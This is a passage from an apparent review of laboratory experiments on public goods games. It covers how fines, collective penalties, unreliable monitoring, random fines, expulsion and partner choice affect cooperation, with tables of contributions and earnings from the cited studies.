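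Jiang and colleagues attribute this to wishful thinking. Each time players gave nothing, the experimenters asked whether they expected a fine, and they said yes less often than they were fined. The gap was widest when the true probability of a fine was about 60%. However, people who expected a fine had a good reason to contribute, and those who contributed were not asked. The answers therefore came mainly from players who thought they would escape a fine, which would make players as a whole look more optimistic than they were.

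| Average given per member (10 needed) | Groups of 2 | Groups of 5 | Groups of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fines | 7.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Fine certain | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.3 |

Larger groups gave less when there were no fines. They also needed a higher probability of a fine to reach the target reliably, although every group of ten reached it when the fine was certain. This last result is fragile because only 16 groups of ten played, across at least four probabilities of a fine.

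Fines also reduced generosity. As the probability rose, fewer players gave 0, but fewer also gave 2, and most gave 1 unit, the smallest amount that avoided a fine. Generous players may have seen that they no longer needed to make up for others' low contributions. But if a group needs some members to give extra, for instance because others cannot contribute, fining only those who give nothing may not raise enough.

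Fines helped at all three probabilities of loss. In sessions with a 20% chance of a fine, 60% of groups of five failed to reach the target when the final loss had a probability of 20%, compared with 35% when it was 50% and 30% when it was 80%. This does not show that risk makes fines more effective, because a higher probability of loss also gave players a stronger reason to reach the target, and contributions rise with that probability even when nobody can punish.

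An earlier preprint, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size*, describes the same experiment. Both papers report 720 students taking part between July and November 2013 and identical average contributions, so they count as one piece of evidence. Both also give a total of 232 groups, but the groups they list by size add up to 200, which accounts for all 720 students.

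In the preprint, earnings in groups of five also rose with the probability of a fine, unlike in Grimalda and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because groups without fines usually missed the target, so there was a lot to gain, and because players who contribute in every round never have to pay a fine. Fines that players impose on one another seldom raise earnings so clearly.

### When the penalty falls on everyone

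In both group experiments, the penalty fell mainly on the free rider. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti instead studied a loss that strikes the whole group for giving too little. This is the experiment that the Max Planck Society described, in which simulated extreme events did not help groups succeed. Its 90 groups of six played the 2008 collective-risk game, in pounds instead of euros, with a 90% chance of loss.

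In two of the three treatments, every member lost money whenever the group fell behind schedule at one of four checks. The loss was £1 each time in one treatment and rose from £1 to £16 in the other. Only 9 of 30 groups avoided every loss in the treatment with the constant loss, and only 12 of 30 did in the treatment with the rising loss.

About a third of the players in each treatment gave less than their fair share, and they did not respond to these losses, which cost them no more than they cost anyone else. A free rider who expects the others to make up the difference has little reason to fear a collective penalty. This supports the view that the fines in the other two experiments worked because they made free riding expensive, and not simply because they added to the group's losses.

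Simulations by Qian, Sun and colleagues (2022) in *Authority or Autonomy?* also suggest that targeted punishment becomes more useful as a danger becomes harder to avert. But the simulations do not include the doubts about blame that seem to have held back Xiao and Kunreuther's players.

### A loss that is certain

Losing money might change how people punish even if chance plays no part. Schosser and Vogt (2011), in *The public loss game*, took the standard four-player game, with 20 tokens each, and subtracted 32 tokens from every player in every period, regardless of what they did. A group that contributed everything broke even, and each member of a group that contributed nothing lost 12 tokens. To make the money feel like the players' own, Schosser and Vogt paid the 96 students two weeks in advance and collected any losses after the session.

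Every group played ten periods with punishment and ten without. Half of the groups began with punishment, and the order made a large difference to the results.

| Order of play | Contribution without punishment | Contribution with punishment | Net earnings without punishment | Net earnings with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without punishment first | 8.3 | 18.4 | −7.0 | −5.0 |
| With punishment first | 5.4 | 15.4 | −8.8 | −14.1 |

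Punishment added about 10 tokens to contributions whether groups played with it first or second. But it produced a net gain only for groups that had first played without it. Groups that began with punishment used it about twice as often and were especially harsh on players who had given far less than they had.

Schosser and Vogt attribute this to reciprocity. In the groups that started without punishment, members learned how willing the others were to cooperate, and groups with high initial contributions tended to keep contributing more once punishment became available. Schosser and Vogt conclude that punishment is worthwhile only if people have already seen others cooperate. Learning the game could also produce this pattern. Players who have watched contributions stay low for ten periods know what free riding costs and may comply as soon as they face the threat of a fine. Players who start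 with punishment are still learning the game and need actual fines to find out how seriously to take the threat. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Results also varied widely between groups. In the order that began with punishment, 5 of the 12 groups still earned more with punishment than without it. One group punished in 64% of all possible cases and lost nearly 40 tokens per player per period. Excluding that group, the average loss with punishment would have been about 12 tokens instead of 14, which is still worse than the average result without punishment.

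Schosser and Vogt ran no groups without the loss. They compared their results with Herrmann and co-workers' data from Bonn, so differences between the laboratories or the students could explain some of the contrast. They also report that earlier experiments without losses found no such order effect, but their own finding comes from only 12 groups in each order and needs repeating.

The certain loss did not make people reluctant to punish. When players met a group member who had given less than they had, they punished 63% of the time in one order and 73% in the other. Xiao and Kunreuther's investors also punished readily when the loss was certain. Free riders in both games could not use a gamble as an excuse, which fits the idea that uncertainty about blame, rather than losing money, discourages punishment.

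### Which experiments can show an effect of risk

The table sorts the four experiments with targeted punishment by what each can reveal about chance.

| Experiment | Who punished | Loss | Could contributions prevent it? | Same game without chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Kunreuther | Partner | Random, every period | Yes | Yes |
| Grimalda and colleagues | Group members | Random, at the end | Yes | No |
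| Jiang and colleagues | Computer | Random, at the end | Yes | No |
| Schosser and Vogt | Group members | Certain, every period | No | Not applicable |

Chance weakened the effect of punishment on investment in one of these designs, the restricted rule in Xiao and Kunreuther's game. That rule still raised investment in the game with chance, but by less than without it. Under their unrestricted rule, chance made punishment less selective but did not change its effect on investment, which was weak with or without chance. These findings do not contradict the results of Grimalda and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues, which are good evidence that sanctions can raise contributions when a group faces an avoidable disaster.

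None of the four tested a random loss that contributions could not prevent, such as a storm that destroys the pool. This matters for punishment because people can usually object that a free rider makes everyone less safe, but if contributions don't reduce the danger, the free rider can argue that the money might have been wasted anyway.

These experiments also do not show whether groups become too poor to punish, as Zhang and co-workers suggest. Xiao and Kunreuther's players received 48 new talers every period. Even an investor who suffered the bad event had 12 left, enough to pay for the heaviest fine, which cost 8. Grimalda and colleagues gave players new tokens for punishment in every period, and the loss came after the last chance to use them. In Jiang and colleagues' game, the computer automatically deducted the cost of fines from everyone.

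## Experiments in which contributions are hard to observe or penalties are random

Xiao and Kunreuther's players always knew whether their partner had invested, even though the outcome depended on chance. In many real groups, people learn only how the shared resource turned out. If an irrigation channel runs low, they may be unable to tell whether the spring was dry or a household skipped its share of the digging. Bad luck can therefore easily make members doubt one another. Experimenters have mostly studied this doubt separately from chance losses, using a pool that always pays out.

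### Bad luck that looks like free riding

Suppose the four players in the worked game see only what they receive from the pool. Chance destroys a quarter of the pool in one round out of four. In one round out of five, exactly one of a member's three partners gives nothing, and in the other rounds all three give 20 tokens.

As before, a member who gave 20 tokens gets 32 back if everyone contributed and 24 if one partner gave nothing. But the member also gets 24 if everyone contributed and chance destroyed a quarter of the pool.

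Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of an observation under each possible cause into the chance of each cause given the observation, shows how suspicious the member should be. A free rider without a random loss occurs in 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 of rounds. Full contributions with a random loss occur in 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 of rounds. The probability that someone free rode, given a share of 24 tokens, is therefore:

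0.15 / (0.15 + 0.20) = 0.43

Bad luck is the more likely explanation. The member has three suspects, and the probability that any particular one was free riding is only 14%, so a fine on one of them would hit a contributor six times out of seven.

| Probability of the random loss | Probability that someone free rode, given a share of 24 | Probability for each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 33% |
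| 10% | 69% | 23% |
| 25% | 43% | 14% |
| 50% | 20% | 7% |

The estimate also depends on how much a member trusts the others. A member who expects a free rider in half of all rounds would put the probability of free riding at 75% after seeing the same 24 tokens. Two honest members can therefore disagree about whether anyone deserves a fine. Bad luck also raises suspicion when everyone has contributed, although a round that pays 32 tokens clears everyone of suspicion.

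### Punishing on unreliable information

Most experiments give players better information than this, in the form of a separate but unreliable report about each person. In *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2011) had 339 students in Sydney play for 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. Players contributed either all 20 tokens or none, and the MPCR was 0.5. In half of the treatments, the computer had a 10% chance of listing a contributor as having given nothing, but it never listed a free rider as a contributor. Depending on the treatment, players either could not punish or could take 3 or 6 tokens from someone for each token they spent.

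| Punishment | Contribution, accurate records | Net earnings, accurate records | Contribution, 10% errors | Net earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 22.0 |
| 3 tokens per token spent | 12.4 | 23.7 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 6 tokens per token spent | 17.6 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

With accurate records, players earned more when punishment was stronger. When records contained errors, players with the ordinary 3-for-1 punishment earned less than the 20 tokens they would have kept if nobody had contributed. The drop from 22.0 to 19.1 tokens was significant in a regression but not in a simple comparison of group averages. The evidence that ordinary punishment failed to raise earnings is therefore stronger than the evidence that it lowered them.

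This limits Gächter, Renner and Sefton's finding that punishment raises earnings in long games, where it becomes rare once everyone contributes. In Ambrus and Greiner's game, errors kept provoking punishment, because at least one member would appear to be a free rider in 27% of rounds even if all three contributed. Players recorded as contributing nothing received an average of 2.2 punishment points under the 3-for-1 rule, which cost them up to 6.7 tokens.

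The more people contribute, the larger the share of accusations that are false. Under the 3-for-1 rule, about 48% of decisions were contributions, so the expected share of contributors among players listed as free riders was about 8%. Under the 6-for-1 rule, 80% of decisions were contributions, and the expected share was about 29%.

Punished free riders were more likely to contribute in the next round, but punished contributors were less likely to. Punishment also discouraged contributors whose records were wrong, but less so, perhaps because they guessed what had happened.

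Grechenig and colleagues varied the amount of error in what players were told about each other's contributions. In their experiment, 192 students in Bonn played the usual four-player game for ten rounds, and each player received a signal about what every other member had given. A wrong signal was a random number between 0 and 20, so it could make a free rider look generous or a generous member look like a free rider. Each player also received 10 extra tokens per round, which they could spend on punishment or keep. Members each earned 30 tokens a round if nobody contributed or punished, and 42 if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished.

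| Accurate signals | Punishment possible | Contribution | Share of opportunities to punish that players used | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 36.7 |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 35.5 |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 31.2 |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | – | 35.3 |

In the experiment by Grechenig and colleagues, players punished about twice as often when signals were 50% accurate as when they were fully accurate, though each punishment was slightly milder. The researchers had expected doubt to make people more reluctant to punish. With poor signals, the option to punish cost each player about 4 tokens per round.

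The rules imply that contributors were often falsely suspected. With 50% accuracy, someone who gave all 20 tokens had a 25% chance of appearing to any one partner to have given fewer than 10. Because each of the three partners received a separate signal, the chance that at least one would see such a low number was 58%, compared with 14% at 90% accuracy.

Punished players who had given at least the group average cut their next contribution by about half a token per punishment point, while those who had given less raised theirs by about 0.7 tokens per point. Neither reaction changed significantly with the accuracy of the signals, so players did not seem to allow for the chance that a punishment was a mistake.

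Inaccurate signals reduced cooperation only when combined with fines. Without punishment, players gave 8.8 tokens when half of the signals were wrong and 9.2 when all were accurate, a difference that was not significant.

### Better information or a different punisher

Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni (2019), in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist?*, calculate how much harsher fines must be when signals are unreliable. They assume that potential free riders are selfish and risk-neutral. In the four-player game, the number of punishment points needed to deter them is:

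4 × (g − s) / (21λ − 1)

Here g is the contribution the punisher wants to enforce, s is the contribution shown in the signal, and λ is the probability that the signal is right. Each point takes away 3 tokens. If everyone is supposed to give 20 and the signal is 0, the fine has to be 12 tokens with accurate signals, about 16 with 75% accuracy and about 25 with 50% accuracy.

Honest contributors pay these fines too. With 50% accuracy, someone who always gives 20 tokens would lose more than 6 tokens per round to false reports. Together with what the punishers spend, these losses would cancel roughly 70% of the 12 tokens that a full contribution adds to the group's earnings. With 75% accuracy, they would cancel nearly a quarter.

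Players can instead buy better information. In Nicklisch and colleagues' experiment, 240 students in Hamburg started with signals that were right half the time and could pay to raise the accuracy to 75% or 100%. Full accuracy cost 0.4 tokens per round in some groups and 2 tokens in others. At the low price, players bought about twice as much information and groups earned more. Hardly anyone bought 75% accuracy. Nicklisch and colleagues interpret this as a wish to avoid mistakes, since someone who only wanted to deter free riders cheaply would often have chosen 75%.

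Players who had bought information punished someone in 44.7% of rounds, compared with 14.3% for those who had not. This gap does not prove that buying information made them punish, because people who already intend to punish may be the ones who buy it. Still, players who could check cheaply rarely punished without checking, so they seem less reckless than the punishers in Bonn, who could not check.

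A single punisher might also avoid some of the damage, since nobody else has the power to punish in revenge. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, gave this power to a fifth member who shared in the pool but could not contribute. In other groups, the four contributors could punish one another. The contributors often punished cooperative members, while the single punisher did so less often. But less accurate signals lowered contributions under both arrangements, and the single punisher never produced significantly more cooperation. When signals were 75% accurate, groups with a single punisher contributed less than the other groups in the second half of the 30 rounds. With only eight groups in each condition, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

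In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) found that groups that decided on punishment by majority vote cooperated and earned more than groups whose members punished individually, whether or not information about contributions was accurate. They attribute this mainly to less antisocial punishment.

Voting can also filter out errors when members have separate information. In Grechenig and colleagues' experiment with 50% accurate signals, if players had fined someone only when at least two of the three others saw a contribution below 10, they would have caught 81% of those who gave nothing and wrongly fined 16% of those who gave everything. If one low signal had been enough, they would have wrongly fined 58%. Voting cannot correct an error that all members share, such as a false public record.

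### Fines of random size

Even when everyone knows who contributed, the size of the fine can depend on chance. Salahshour and colleagues tested this online with 320 people from 41 countries. In each of 20 rounds, players in groups of four received 10 coins each, and the experimenters doubled the pool. In the control groups, each coin spent on punishment took exactly 3 coins from the target. In the other groups, the computer drew this number at random from between 2 and 4, 1 and 5, or 0 and 6. The average was always 3, but under the widest range a player who spent 2 coins could take anything from 0 to 12.

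| Measure per player and round | Fixed multiplier | Multiplier between 0 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings (coins) | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Chance of punishing at least one person | 35% | 53% |
| Coins spent on punishment | 1.95 | 2.8 |
| Coins spent on antisocial punishment | 0.42 | 0.93 |

Even with punishment, players in the control groups earned only about the 10 coins they would have had if nobody had contributed. Players under the widest range earned little more than half of that. They also contributed less, with many giving about half of their coins and 31% giving at least 8 on average, compared with 62% in the control groups.

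Salahshour and colleagues suggest that random fines weaken the link between behaviour and punishment. They suggest that a small offence may bring a heavy fine, which seems unfair and angers the person fined, who then takes it out on others. Players who had just been punished did spend more on punishing others, including contributors, which is consistent with part of this explanation. But the experiment did not measure anger and was not designed to identify the cause.

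The statistical support is also weak. When Salahshour and colleagues controlled for how much each group punished and how much it gave in the first round, the link between random fines and lower contributions was no longer significant, but the estimated effect shrank by only about a third. Antisocial punishment may therefore explain part of the fall in contributions, and the fall may also have caused some of the antisocial punishment.

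### Fines that may never arrive

In *Cooperation and Punishment under Uncertain Enforcement* (Sousa, 2010), 96 students in Nottingham played a public goods game in fixed groups of four for ten rounds. The marginal per capita return (MPCR) was 0.4, and each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from the target. After the students chose their punishments, a draw from a bingo cage determined whether the group's punishments took effect. If they didn't, the punishers paid nothing and the targets never learned of the punishments.

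| Probability that punishment took effect | Contribution | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.2 | 22.8 |
| 80% | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 22.5 |

Contributions rose over time when the probability that a fine took effect was 100% or 80%, but fell when it was 20%. The differences in earnings were not significant, partly because groups whose fines rarely took effect also rarely paid for them.

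Simple incentives can explain this pattern. A player gains 12 tokens by giving nothing, so a fine that takes effect 80% of the time has to be 15 tokens to cancel the gain, which three punishers can easily impose. A fine that takes effect 20% of the time has to be 60 tokens, but a lone free rider earns only 44 in the round, and Sousa's rules capped fines at what a player had earned. No permitted fine could have deterred a selfish, risk-neutral player unless it took effect at least 27% of the time.

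Players also seemed to remember unpunished offences. The more fines someone had escaped through luck, the more points others later assigned them. This did not make up for weak enforcement, because the later fines were just as likely to fail.

The threat of a fine can raise contributions even when no one is fined. Skatova and Ferguson (2013), in *Individual differences in behavioural inhibition explain free riding in public good games*, told 79 students that an automatic rule might fine them for giving less than their group's average. In a block of games where no fines were imposed, the students gave more than they did without the threat, but less than in a block where the rule was enforced.

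Fines that failed a fifth of the time did little damage in Nottingham, while fines of random size did much more online. One possible explanation is that a failed fine in Sousa's game cost nobody anything and stayed secret, whereas in the online game the punisher paid regardless of the multiplier and players saw the results. The experiments also differed in length, participants and stakes, so it is uncertain which difference mattered.

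### A risky resource with hidden contributions

None of these experiments combined hidden contributions with a pool that chance could destroy, so applying their results to such a resource requires inference. Fines between members would most likely do worse than they did in Bonn. In the example with four players, each partner starts with a 7% chance of being the free rider. A signal of 0 that is right only half the time would raise that to 59%, while a low payout from the pool raises it to only 14%. Members who punished because of a low payout would be acting on much weaker evidence than the players who already lost money by punishing.

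Knowing whether chance had caused a loss would only partly help. If a rain gauge showed that the season had been normal, members would know from a payout of 24 tokens that someone had free ridden, but not who. A record of each member's contribution would show whether anyone had free ridden and who it was, and Nicklisch and colleagues' results suggest that people would pay for such a record if it were cheap.

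Penalising the whole group avoids the need to identify anyone. *Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring* (Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports more cooperation when groups could commit to a collective punishment whenever total output missed a target. But the players saw the total exactly. If chance can lower the total, a group that fined everyone for any payout below 32 tokens would punish itself in a quarter of all rounds even if every member always contributed. Experiments with accidental contributions have found that expelling a suspect carries the same risk of error. A mistaken expulsion is also harder to undo than a fine.

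Groups that cannot tell bad luck from free riding may therefore do better to wait for clearer information before punishing. They would still face the ordinary free-rider problem, but in the Bonn experiment this uncertainty alone did not make it significantly worse.

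## Experiments on excluding free riders

A group that knows who is free riding can expel them instead of paying to fine them. In two experiments where members could vote people out, they saw exactly what everyone had contributed, and the pool always paid out. Expulsion raised contributions in both and probably raised net earnings, but the pools paid unusually high returns.

### Voting people out of a group

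In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) had Brown University students play a public goods game for 15 periods in groups of 16. Each student received 10 experimental dollars per period, and the MPCR was 0.2. In the version with expulsion, members could vote to expel anyone after seeing the contributions. If at least half of the current members voted against a player, that player was permanently expelled and each person who had voted for the expulsion paid 25 experimental cents, worth about one US cent. Votes that fell short cost nothing, but everyone could see how many votes each player had received.

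Expelled players joined a second group, where they received only 5 dollars per period and could not vote. With a marginal per capita return of 0.2, contributing makes a group richer only if it has more than five members. The second group never grew large enough, and most of its members soon gave nothing.

Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, tested much smaller groups. Their 96 students in Bonn played in fixed groups of six, with 10 tokens each per period and an MPCR of 0.6. They played ten periods with expulsion and ten without, and half the groups started with expulsion. Each member had one free vote per period. Expelling someone took three votes in a group of five or six, and two in a group of three or four. Expelled players kept receiving 10 tokens per period but took no further part in the game.

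| | Brown University | Bonn |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 16 | 6 |
| Earnings per period if everyone contributes everything | 32 dollars | 36 tokens |
| Earnings per period after expulsion | About 5 dollars | 10 tokens |
| Contributions without expulsion | Fell from 67% to 8% | Fell sharply |
| Contributions of remaining members with expulsion | Rose from 83% to 98% by period 12 | Rose to over 80% |
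| Net earnings with expulsion, counting expelled players | Higher in every game | Higher, but the evidence is weaker |

The Brown figures in the table come from students who played first without expulsion and then with it. Other groups at Brown played two games with expulsion, and in the second game every remaining member gave everything from period 10 to period 13. Average earnings were higher in every one of the 12 games with expulsion than in any of the four games without it. In Bonn, the gain in net earnings was significant only at the 7% level.

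Groups at Brown that had first played without expulsion expelled an average of 4.5 players once they had the option. Groups that had the option from the start expelled an average of 2.25 in their first game and 1.25 in their second. The Bonn groups expelled 33 of the 96 players, four of them in the last period, when expulsion no longer mattered. Even if expelled players are counted as giving nothing, contributions in Bonn averaged about 70%, well above those without expulsion.

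Players at Brown expelled only the lowest contributor or the two lowest together. A few people voted to expel generous members, but never enough to succeed. A single spiteful player can fine a contributor, but expelling one requires votes from half the group.

Votes also worked as warnings. At Brown, each vote against a player who stayed in the group was associated with an increase of about 0.4 dollars in that player's next contribution. Cinyabuguma and colleagues attribute much of the success of expulsion to these warnings, because groups could raise contributions while expelling few people.

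Contributions at Brown collapsed in the last period, when no vote would follow. The researchers concluded that members had contributed mainly out of fear, and that the threat of exclusion had kept them from learning to trust one another. However, students who played a second game started it with even higher contributions, so the collapse did no visible lasting damage.

The rules also partly explain the contrast with Fehr and Gächter's partners, who kept contributing to the end. Those players could be fined after their final contribution, but expulsion is a threat only if the game continues. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote to expel others only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. When they also expected a vote on punishment after the tenth round, they gave more in the rounds before that vote.

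### Why expulsion paid off

In both experiments, members could lose much more from expulsion than they could gain by free riding. In Bonn, a player who kept all 10 tokens while the other five gave everything gained 4 tokens in that period. If expelled, that player then lost 26 tokens in every later period, compared with staying in a fully cooperative group. At Brown, the gain was 8 dollars and the loss 27 dollars per period. By contrast, in the four-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, the gain and the loss per round are both 12 tokens.

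The high returns also make any increase in contributions more profitable. Full cooperation multiplied a group's money by 3.2 at Brown and by 3.6 in Bonn, but by only 1.6 in Fehr and Gächter's experiment. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues contrast their result with those of costly fines, which often fail to raise net earnings. Part of that difference must come from the higher returns, so these experiments do not establish that expulsion is more efficient than fines.

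The remaining members did not gain from having one person fewer, because the MPCR did not change when the group shrank. If five players in Bonn gave everything, each earned 30 tokens with or without a free rider in the group, and an expelled free rider lost 30 tokens.

Most of the people expelled at Brown had contributed something, just over 6 dollars on average in their last period as members. Losing such a contributor cost each remaining member about 1.20 dollars in every later period, nearly five times the one-off fee for a successful vote. In Bonn, a free rider who reformed completely would have added 6 tokens per period to every other member's earnings. Expelling that person gives up this possible gain, so a fine can be better if it is likely to work.

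### Choosing and leaving partners

People who cannot expel a free rider may still be able to stop dealing with one. One person can leave a partner without a vote. The free rider keeps any other partners, whereas expulsion cuts them off from the whole group. Leaving works best when people cooperate in pairs. A farmer can stop lending tools to one neighbour, but a farmer who abandons a shared irrigation channel also stops cooperating with everyone who maintained it.

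Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, studied partner choice in online groups of 24. Each player began with five partners and chose in each of 12 rounds whether to cooperate or defect with all of them. Two cooperators earned 4 points each from their link, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a cooperator met a defector, the cooperator lost 1 point and the defector earned 7. Players could periodically cut links without the other player's consent or propose new ones, which formed only if the other player accepted.

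When players could change partners every round or every three rounds, cooperation mostly stayed between 80% and 100% until it collapsed near the end. In groups with fixed partners, cooperation declined steadily. One change of partner every three rounds was enough to raise cooperation significantly.

Players seldom cut links to punish others, though. Only 10% of their changes were cuts, and cooperators accepted about 40% of the links that defectors proposed. Cutting a link to a defector saved 1 point per round, while adding a link to a cooperator earned 4, so players who could make only a few changes had good reason to add links rather than cut them. Cooperation spread mainly because cooperators avoided linking with defectors and defectors seldom proposed links to cooperators.

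Wang and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 points to a defector and two defectors lost 1 point each. Cutting a bad link was now worth more than adding a good one. The share of cuts rose to 22%, and in seven of the nine games with changeable partners, cooperation was over 90% in at least nine of the 12 rounds. The same 108 people played all 94 games, averaging about 21 games each, so the results may not describe people who are new to such a situation.

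Being free to leave a group does not protect cooperators if free riders can follow them. Cinyabuguma and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment by Ehrhart and Keser in which players could join any group without permission, and groups sustained little cooperation. Players in Wang's networks could refuse new partners. *Mutual choice of partner and communication in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2018) also reports that cooperation rose strongly when both partners had to agree to be paired, which let them form long-lasting partnerships.

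Partner choice can also make people compete to look generous. In *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans* (Barclay and Willer, 2007), two people could each give up to $10, which the experimenters doubled, before a third person played with one of them. People gave more when the third person could choose between them than when that person only knew what they had given. The third person more often chose the more generous one, but was more sceptical of generosity when people had more to gain from faking it.

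This competition does not always appear. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* found that the chance of being chosen had no effect beyond that of being observed. The difference may arise because a chosen person received new money to play with in the 2007 experiment but might receive nothing in the later one.

### Exclusion compared with fines

Voting to expel someone costs the voter little or nothing at the time, unlike imposing a fine, but the group later loses a contributor. The low cost makes second-order free riding less tempting, although at Brown a player could still save 25 cents by leaving others to cast the votes needed for a majority.

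Expulsion also limits retaliation, because the expelled player can no longer vote or punish. Leaving a partner gives the same protection. *To Punish or to Leave* (Martin and Cushman, 2015) describes a pilot experiment in which people could reduce a partner's earnings but then had to play with the same partner again. Almost nobody made the reduction, and participants explained afterwards that they feared retaliation.

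But a fine leaves the relationship intact. Martin and Cushman cite an experiment by Krasnow and colleagues in which people who had punished an uncooperative partner later trusted that partner as much as one who had always cooperated. People who had not punished such partners tended to avoid them. Punishing someone can thus be a sign that the punisher still expects cooperation, while leaving suggests that the person has given up on it.

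Temporary exclusion might combine the advantages of both. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Masclet in which each period had a second stage of shared activity, and a single vote could exclude someone from it for that period. Contributions in the first stage rose whether or not voting cost anything. Kittel and Neuhofer point out in *Long-and Short-term Exclusion in the Public Goods Game* that, in theory, the length of an exclusion should not matter when voting is costly, because selfish players would never pay to exclude anyone. But players at Brown voted to expel people at their own expense, so this prediction does not settle how long an exclusion should last.

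### When a low contribution is an accident

Members sometimes give little by accident. Liddell (2018), in *Punishment in public goods games*, studies a version of the game in which chance changes what each player contributes, and everyone sees both the intended and the actual amount. A player who meant to give 7 points might end up giving 3, or the reverse.

In one experiment with this game, 351 students at Indiana University each played with four computer-controlled players, though the instructions said that the others might be people. A student could fine another player, giving up a quarter of a point for each point removed, or exclude that player without giving up any points. The students relied more on a player's actual contribution when deciding whether to fine, and more on the intended contribution when deciding whether to exclude. They already did this in the first phase, before the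 computer-controlled players began to punish anyone.

Another experiment with 258 students tested whether people fined unlucky players for failing to guard against accidents. In one version, the computer replaced half of all contributions with a random number from 0 to 10, so nobody could have prevented a low result. When imposing fines, students relied on actual contributions as much as before. When deciding whom to exclude, they relied on actual contributions more than students in the version where players kept some control.

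Students also copied the standards of the computer-controlled players when excluding people, but not when fining them. If the computer-controlled players excluded people for low actual contributions, the students also gave actual contributions more weight. A group's habits might therefore lead its members to exclude people for bad luck.

The students reserved exclusion mainly for players who did not respond to fines. Some computer-controlled players raised their contributions after a fine, and others kept giving little. For one typical low contribution, students were about 25 percentage points less likely to exclude a player who responded to fines than one who did not. Among players they did not exclude, they were about 17 points more likely to fine those who responded.

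These experiments made exclusion unusually easy. It was free, and a new computer-controlled player immediately took the excluded player's place, so the group lost nothing. The students also earned course credit rather than money.

Martin and Cushman found a similar difference between real people playing for money. One player in each pair chose between two dice to divide $4. The fair die split the money evenly two thirds of the time, and the selfish die usually gave the roller everything. Either die could produce either result, so someone who chose the fair die could still end up with all the money.

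Among 31 people who could add to or subtract from the roller's earnings, 14 responded to the choice of die and 14 to the result. Among another 31 who could stay with the roller or switch to someone else, 24 responded to the choice of die and eight to the result. Martin and Cushman suggest that intentions predict a partner's future behavior better than results do. Punishing in their experiment was free and took effect only one time in twelve, which may have affected how people used it.

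### Exclusion when the pool itself can be lost

No experiment seems to have combined exclusion with a pool that can be lost by chance, so any prediction has to be based on results from safe pools and accidental contributions.

If exclusion depends mainly on intentions and members can see one another's contributions, a loss that nobody caused should not change it much. The known risk of a loss might change it more, because someone who keeps their money out of a risky pool can claim to be cautious. This excuse might protect people from exclusion even more than from fines.

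The value of membership also falls as the probability of loss rises, by an amount that depends on the pool. With a 25% chance of losing the pool, the gap between what a member of a fully cooperative group earns and what an expelled player earns would shrink from 26 to 17 tokens per period in Bonn and from 27 to 19 dollars at Brown. In the game with a multiplier of 1.6, it would shrink from 12 tokens to 4. An experiment that added random loss to the Bonn game might therefore find that expulsion still worked well, but the same loss could remove most of its effect in a game with a pool that returns less.

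Zhang and co-workers raise the difficulty that a group may be too poor after a loss to pay for punishment. Voting avoids this, since members with no money left could still have voted in Bonn. But expulsion would leave fewer people to rebuild the resource, and a player who gave little because a loss had wiped out their savings might look like a free rider.

People's expectations about finding new partners may also affect which remedy they choose. In *Motivations to reciprocate cooperation and punish defection* (Arai, Tooby and Cosmides, 2022), 519 people in the United States and 520 in Japan played a game in which one person trusts another with money and can punish a poor return. People who thought others around them could easily find new partners returned more money and punished less. They may have been reluctant to punish partners who could leave.

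This evidence is correlational, and people who see others as mobile may differ in other ways. Participants noticed the experiment's hint about switching partners, but their behaviour seemed to depend on their everyday experience. In *Motivational systems in dyadic cooperation are designed for reputation-based partner choice*, cues that people were competing to be chosen made them want to cooperate more and punish less.

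A disaster that strikes a whole district could make leaving a current partner less attractive, because few people there will have anything to offer a new one. If losses strike families separately, the unlucky can still look for better-off partners, but their current partners can also replace them. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* reports that freedom to choose partners can widen the gap between rich and poor when partners differ in what they can contribute.

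When members are easy to replace, they may also get less help after bad luck. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which people who can replace their partners help more when observed but less when unobserved, because they have less reason to keep any particular partner able to return the favour. The model has no shared pool, but it suggests that where losses strike members separately, being free to drop partners could undermine the insurance that makes group membership valuable.

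## Experiments on changing how the resource is divided

A group that expels a free rider loses whatever that person might have contributed later. If the group instead changes how it divides the pool, everyone can stay, the free rider can get little or nothing, and nobody has to pay to impose a fine. This requires a resource that people can divide, such as water, fish or money.

In most of these experiments the pool could not be lost by chance, and the shares were set by an outsider, by all the members together or by a leader who could keep part of the pool, rather than by a fixed formula. Contributions rose under all three arrangements, but leaders kept most of the gains.

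### An outsider divides the pool

Stoddard, Cox and Walker (2021), in *Incentivizing provision of collective goods*, had an "allocator" divide the pool. The allocator saw what each member had given but could neither contribute nor take a share. The experimenters paid the allocator more when the pool was larger, so the allocator had a reason to reward contributors. A local official who allocates water to the people who maintain an irrigation system is in a similar position.

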